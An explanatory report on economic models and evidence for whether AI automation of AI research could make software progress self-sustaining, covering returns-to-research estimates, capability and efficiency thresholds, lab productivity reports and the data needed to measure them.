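Chan and colleagues used the same model to estimate when progress would reach ten times its current pace. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

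For the first doubling, they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. To simplify the sum, they rounded up to nine doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on λ, which the historical ratio cannot determine. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.3, it takes about six years and roughly a trillionfold gain in efficiency. A λ above 1 is hard to believe.

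The result also depends on the starting speed. Ho and Whitfill's threefold yearly growth for language models implies a doubling time of 7.6 months, which would lengthen the calculated time from 17 months to 29. Chan and colleagues also assume that compute and data do not become bottlenecks and that r does not fall.

A constant r is unrealistic over so many doublings, because efficiency must eventually approach physical limits. Davidson and Houlden therefore subtract a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Starting from their central estimate of 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the limit. They guess that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI systems able to do all AI research. At the midpoint of 11, acceleration would end after a roughly 70-fold efficiency gain.

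Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. The percentages depend on their judgments about the starting speed, r and the distance to the limit. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and place little faith in the exact numbers.

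### Extrapolating to a much larger research workforce

In the historical data, research staff roughly doubled each year. Full automation could increase the workforce far more, and much more suddenly. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises research labor 900-fold, which would take almost eight years at the recent growth rate of laboratory staff.

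Chan and colleagues estimate that the workforce could be larger still. OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens used in a run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands.

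The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's work. Ten million AI systems would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

Even with an accurate figure for the workforce, the historical ratio would not be enough to calculate how much progress would speed up at the moment of automation. In the Jones law, a 900-fold rise in research input multiplies the rate of progress by 900^λ. The speedup is 59-fold if λ is 0.6, 900-fold if λ is 1, and about 14,000-fold if λ is 1.40, the value Chan and colleagues used for their 17-month estimate. With a 14,000-fold speedup, a year of progress would take 38 minutes. Chan and colleagues' calculation avoids this result because it starts from today's pace and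 includes no sudden jump in labor.

The absurd result arises because the Jones law sets no limit on parallel work. In practice, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Past data provide little evidence of where such limits lie, because research teams have never been large enough to reach them.

Davidson and Houlden model extra researchers and faster researchers differently. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate work and share the same compute. Having each researcher think 30 times as fast adds no duplication and speeds up progress 5.5-fold. Together, the two changes speed up progress about 15-fold. Surveys of AI researchers imply speedups of 10- to 28-fold, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because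 earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

Training runs are one process that extra researchers cannot divide among themselves. Training the most advanced models can take three months or more, so if doublings soon take less than five days each, they could not each include a new run of that length. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay acceleration rather than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut the length of a run to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Researchers could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how far either approach would go.

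### Cheaper training does not directly add researchers

The threshold assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research input. This follows directly only for inference efficiency, but most estimates of r for AI come from training efficiency.

Suppose a developer follows the Chinchilla law and scales parameters and data in equal proportion as training compute grows. If better algorithms let the developer match an old model with half the training compute, the new model needs about 29 percent fewer parameters. The same chips can then run about 41 percent more copies, or half a doubling on a log scale. If all gains worked this way, an r of 1.4 for training would correspond to only 0.7 for inference, which is below the threshold.

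In practice, researchers also make inference more efficient in ways that do not affect training, and the limited price data suggest that inference efficiency has grown at least as fast as training efficiency. But Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns to research effort are under the two measures.

Developers can also use more efficient training to build a better model instead of a smaller one. To include this case, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI systems, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to r imply that the same gain is worth two doublings. With a training-based r of 0.8, progress would fade under the first assumption and accelerate under the second.

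A developer can use a given saving in training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the model, to make the model more capable, or partly for each. Counting both uses in full would count the same saving twice. A complete measure of r would have to combine improvements in training and inference without this double counting.

### Are more copies as good as better researchers?

A deeper problem with treating better AI systems as equivalent to more of them is that the Jones law represents research input as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI points out that, under this standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

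If this is wrong, r could be higher or lower than estimated. More capable AI systems might increase research input by more than the number of extra copies suggests, which would make existing estimates too low. But a company whose models improved only in efficiency could end up running an enormous number of copies that all fail at the same problems.

METR has some evidence of the second effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent speedup. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results are only suggestive because they come from a single run on one narrow task. But if the gains from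 spending more on AI work level off this early, doubling the number of AI researchers would increase research input by much less than a factor of two.

### Requiring both efficiency and capability

Tadepalli replaces the single measure of research input with a range of tasks. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Progress requires all the tasks, so extra work on some cannot easily make up for neglecting others.

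If efficiency grows without capability, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Let h be the share of such tasks. With unlimited AI labor on all the other tasks, total research can exceed what people would do alone by at most this factor:

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between researchers and compute. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's GATE model, which makes the outer exponent about 2.56. The limit is then 5.9 times the research people would do alone if half the tasks require people, and about 370 times if a tenth do.

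If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, they can do more tasks, but a fixed number of them must divide their time among those tasks. A company with 1,000 people and enough compute to run the equivalent of 3,000 AI researchers can then do at most four times as much research as the people alone, however many tasks the AI systems can do.

Self-sustaining progress therefore requires two ratios above 1. The efficiency ratio is the familiar r, applied mainly to inference:

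efficiency ratio = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

The second ratio measures whether the limit set by human-only tasks rises fast enough. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons for software tasks. Since 2023, these have doubled every 131 days, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. About 46 percent of that growth comes from better software, which leaves 0.88 log points a year if training compute stops growing.

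The next step is to convert longer time horizons into new tasks that AI systems can do. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems take over 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The human-only share then shrinks by 1.31 log points for every log point of growth in the time horizon, or about 1.16 a year with fixed training compute. Dividing by research growth and by 1 − σ gives:

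capability ratio = 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both ratios are above 1, but both 95 percent intervals include values below it. The interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli varied the six inputs in 200,000 simulations:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability ratio above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency ratio above 1 | 7% |
| Neither ratio above 1 | 7% |

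The 49 percent figure is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of self-sustaining progress. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and the simulations leave out experimental compute. Counting it as a research input would lower the efficiency ratio to 0.80.

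Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs instead would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. Both conditions hold in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

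The evidence that the capability ratio is well above the threshold is weak. The 60 percent figure depends on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. None of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Including tasks longer than one hour in the fit would lower the ratio from 3.45 to 1.37. Using the slower growth in time horizons since 2019 as well would lower it to about 0.9.

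METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear instructions, which much research lacks. If tasks without those features make up a large part of AI research, success on longer test tasks would overstate how quickly the human-only share shrinks. The model also has an error in the other direction, because it excludes acceleration driven by superhuman judgment. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task. Some human-only work always remains in the model, so it never reaches full automation.

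### Multiplying three effects

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback as a chain of three effects. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems increase research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains itself if the product of the three is above 1:

r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

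If AI systems did all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubled research effort, the last two effects would multiply to 1, and the condition would reduce to r above 1. The full condition also applies when people still do part of the research.

The authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Across models, each extra log point of training compute (2.7 times as much) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points on the index. They assume that a log point of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. With r at 1, one more point on the index must then raise research effort by at least:

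1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.154 log points, or about 15 percent

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress at Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made research there about 15 percent more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its first coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff in a 2026 survey said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this gives:

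ln 4/16 = 0.087 log points, or about 9 percent per point

Multiplying 1, 0.087 and 6.5 gives 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining progress requires.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity on their own work, but research also requires compute. If human work accounts for a third of research input, making it four times as productive raises research effort by only 59 percent. The increase per point would then be about 3 percent instead of 9.

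However, an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added 0.17 log points, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, so they do not rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

The result depends just as much on r. With the recent increase of 0.087 log points per index point, the product reaches 1 if r is about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, 1.89, would be enough. The same survey answers imply a feedback loop that is either half as strong as needed or already self-sustaining, depending on which published r is correct.

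Another weakness is the assumption that algorithms and training compute are interchangeable. If algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger models, as the retraining experiments suggest, a log point of efficiency might add fewer than 6.5 points when training compute is fixed. If it added 4 points, research effort would have to increase by 0.25 log points, or about 28 percent.

Passing the threshold once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI systems can improve. If each algorithm uses half the compute, even reducing one's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole process. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI systems learned to improve the second algorithm too.

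### Feedback between software, hardware and the economy

The calculations so far hold hardware fixed. If AI also speeds up chip design or generates revenue that companies spend on more chips, progress could sustain itself even when r for software is below 1.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general condition for such cases. Cunningham and colleagues explain it with a table of how strongly each accumulating input, such as algorithms or computing capacity, affects the growth of every other. Progress sustains itself if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from its entries, is above 1.

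Suppose that a 1 percent rise in the level of software increases the amount of new software produced each year by 0.7 percent and the amount of new hardware by 0.4 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in the level of hardware increases new hardware by 0.7 percent and new software by 0.4 percent. Each sector's growth would slow if the other stood still, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both levels rise by 1 percent, yearly additions in both sectors rise by 1.1 percent. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, and because it is above 1, growth in both sectors accelerates.

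Chan and colleagues also report that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The hardware part of the loop would be slower because companies need years to build chip factories but can use a better algorithm almost immediately.

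## Does the comparison still work now that AI does part of the research?

Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth no longer gives a reliable r for the leading AI companies, because AI systems now do part of the research. Staff growth therefore understates growth in research input, and the ratio overstates r. The error could be large, but the companies have not published the data needed to correct it.

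Suppose a laboratory's research staff doubles in a year while better AI tools make each person 1.5 times as productive. Leaving experimental compute aside, research input triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). If algorithmic efficiency also triples, the estimated returns to research are ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.58, when only staff growth is counted, but ln 3/ln 3, or 1, when the AI contribution is included.

The table repeats the calculation for other gains in productivity, with staff still doubling and efficiency still tripling.

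| Productivity gain from AI during the year | Growth in research input (log points) | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| 1.25-fold | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold | 1.39 | 0.79 |

Only the change in AI's effect on productivity during the year matters. If AI had already made everyone 1.5 times as productive at the start of the year and still did so at the end, research input would only have doubled, and 1.58 would be correct. An analyst therefore needs to know how much AI raised researchers' productivity at both the start and the end of the year.

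Most published estimates of r largely avoid this problem because their efficiency data end before AI contributed much to research. The computer vision data stop in 2022 and the main language-model data in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labor out of their estimate of r = 1 partly for this reason. An estimate that used efficiency growth from 2026 would have to include AI labor.

Even with a perfect count of AI labor, the simple ratio would be inaccurate, because a sudden rise in AI labor, like a burst of hiring, departs from balanced growth and makes the ratio too low for a time. Omitting AI labor makes the ratio too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

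### How much research spending goes to AI labor?

To include AI labor, Cunningham and colleagues add a third term to the spending-weighted average of growth in staff and experimental compute. The new term is growth in the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by its share of research spending, s_AI:

g_I = s_people g_people + s_experiments g_experiments + s_AI g_AI

No published figure for s_AI was found. The closest thing is in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a July product announcement in which OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, while AI agents' token use inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI adds that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

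A 100-fold increase is hard to interpret without the starting share, which cannot have been above 1 percent. If coding inference rose from 0.1 to 10 percent of research compute, the share left for experiments and other work fell from 99.9 to 90 percent. These changes cancel in the weighted average because the formula assumes an extra dollar is worth the same in every use. The shift shows that OpenAI now finds AI labor worth buying, but moving chips from one use to another does not by itself increase measured research input.

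The formula also counts an hour of computing the same whether it runs a weak model or a strong one. To adjust for model quality, Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates of how far extra inference compute can replace a better model. These imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect as 16 to 35 percent more inference compute. If AI labor accounted for 10 percent of research spending, each point would raise research input by 1.5 to 3 percent. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then have added 0.24 to 0.48 log points to research input. These figures are rough because the estimates combine two studies of different tasks and earlier models.

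### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes in detail how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than the human staff worked.

An agent's running time is a poor measure of its work, because an agent can spend hours on a failed attempt or on a task that nobody would have paid a person to do. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, labor at OpenAI would be 4.1 times what the staff alone supplied. But high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

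The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown significantly, so the increase cannot all be attributed to agents.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

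| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents and change their choices as agents improve, so a doubled success rate does not mean that agents do twice as much research.

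Spending rose even faster than success. The median researcher went from using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). These amounts are based on the prices outside customers pay, so they indicate use rather than OpenAI's costs.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure in several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

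Anthropic's staff surveys are weaker evidence. The fourfold productivity gain came from a poll of 130 people on Slack, and the surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

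For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

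METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic had put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two in a public document. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97.

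Acceleration on this scale would badly distort the ratio of software progress to staff growth. Suppose larger training runs produced half of Anthropic's earlier capability growth, software produced the rest, and training runs still contribute at the same pace. For total growth to double, software's contribution would have to triple. If staff growth stayed the same, the ratio would also triple, even if the returns to research had not changed.

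METR's estimate also cannot be used directly as growth in research input, because it measures the result of research. Converting it to input growth requires a value for λ. If AI labor alone doubled the rate of progress, it doubled research input at λ = 1 and quadrupled it at λ = 0.5.

AI could be contributing to a company's research even if the company has seen no acceleration. Under the Jones law, research input has to keep growing just to maintain a steady rate of progress, and AI labor could supply part of that growth, particularly if the company hires slowly. A staff-based ratio would then be too high.

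### Why a faster task is not more research input

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported finishing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without helping the project much.

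One of METR's survey questions comes close to measuring the input needed to calculate the ratio. METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. An answer of two would mean that AI had doubled that person's contribution, measured in staff.

Respondents also estimated that their gain in value was 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026. The gain therefore grew 1.54-fold in a year (2 / 1.3), or 0.43 log points, which is close to the 1.5-fold gain in the example at the start of this section. They expected a 2.5-fold gain in March 2027, which would add only another 0.22 log points.

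If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, adding 0.43 to OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 lowers the staff-based r from 1.29 to 0.86. In the calculation that includes experimental compute, r falls only from 0.96 to 0.85, because labor has a weight of one third. These figures are illustrative, since most of METR's respondents do not work at leading AI companies and the staff data cover earlier years.

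The answers may also be too high. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the 2026 survey reported gains of at least tenfold on two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

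Exaggeration matters less for growth than for levels. If respondents overstated their gains by the same proportion in both years, the error would cancel and growth would still be 1.54-fold. But respondents estimated their 2025 gains from memory in 2026, and those estimates may be no more accurate than their estimates for 2026.

Speeding up one research task also raises research input by less than the speedup suggests, because the other tasks become bottlenecks. Suppose coding used to take 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Coding now takes 10 percent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 percent, so the same work takes 70 percent as long and the researcher is 1.43 times as productive. If labor has a weight of one third in research input, that input rises by only 13 percent. An analyst who entered the fourfold speedup directly would count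 this as a 300 percent increase.

### Data that would repair the ratio

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that AI companies could feasibly publish. The most useful ones for estimating r are:

| Measurement | What outsiders have now | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff by role and seniority | Mostly total headcount | Growth in research labor |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI inference | Partial estimates, with none for inference | The weight on each input |
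| Experimental compute by research area, over several years | Estimates for single years | Growth in experimental compute |
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Surveys and usage figures | The contribution of AI labor |

Data on training compute may be the most valuable, because efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about whether software progress could sustain itself. Better staff data alone would not make estimates of efficiency growth more certain.

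OpenAI argues in its September report that governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. However, the company's own figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents, and do not include the staff numbers or spending shares needed to calculate r.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. But calculating r does not require absolute amounts. A company could set its staff, compute and training efficiency to 100 in the first year and publish how each changed, along with its spending shares. Outside evaluators could check the underlying records, as METR did at Anthropic, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators.

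### Experiments with compute and AI labor

Even with better records, the effects of compute and labor would be hard to separate because the two grew together. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is expensive with human researchers, and suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead.

Such an experiment could estimate λ. If teams given twice as much of every input improved efficiency 41 percent faster than the others, λ would be 0.5. With an r of 1.2 from the historical record, β would then be about 0.42. As long as the historical r is correct, researchers could estimate β this way without running the experiment for years to observe ideas getting harder to find.

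Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones, and how much of past progress came from better data. They acknowledge that few organizations could afford tests at the largest scale.

Comparing researchers who have AI with those who don't is becoming difficult. In a February update on a trial with software developers, METR (2026) reported that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while waiting for an AI agent. METR considered the resulting estimate a bad proxy for AI's real effect on productivity. Giving teams different models, or different budgets for the same model, would avoid asking anyone to work without AI.

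A compute experiment would have to limit all the compute a team can use, because limiting only one project would mostly measure how easily researchers switch to another. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. The following week, the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

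### The apple-picking objection

Experiments with today's AI may reveal little about full automation. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where an AI system quickly takes the fruit within its reach and more copies of the same system then find very little. People can reach higher, so a company gets the most for its money by using AI agents first and then returning to human researchers.

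Evidence from small language models fits this description. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on one such model for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT competition, human contributors introduced an optimizer that cut training time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 percent each.

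METR's own test on NanoGPT supports this, since agents stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars. People had put an estimated $250,000 of effort into the same problem, according to The Decoder. But METR did not test the newest models. On OpenAI's own NanoGPT evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 percent, so a new generation of models may find improvements that extra copies of the old one could not.

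If the apple-picking model is right, doubling the number of agents in an experiment would give a λ close to zero. That estimate would be correct for those agents on that problem, but it would not show that progress must fade once AI can do every part of the research. Fully capable systems could find the deeper ideas that currently require people, and each of those ideas might make more easy improvements possible.

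Anthropic's results do not refute the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic keeps introducing better models, and its human researchers keep supplying new ideas for agents to refine. Returns could therefore look steady across the company even if each model soon ran out of improvements to find on its own.

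Repeating the same experiment with each new model would show whether the point where agents stall is moving, and how fast. Experiments that vary the compute of human teams would avoid the objection, since they do not depend on what AI can do. But they would measure how much human researchers need compute, and AI researchers might need more or less.
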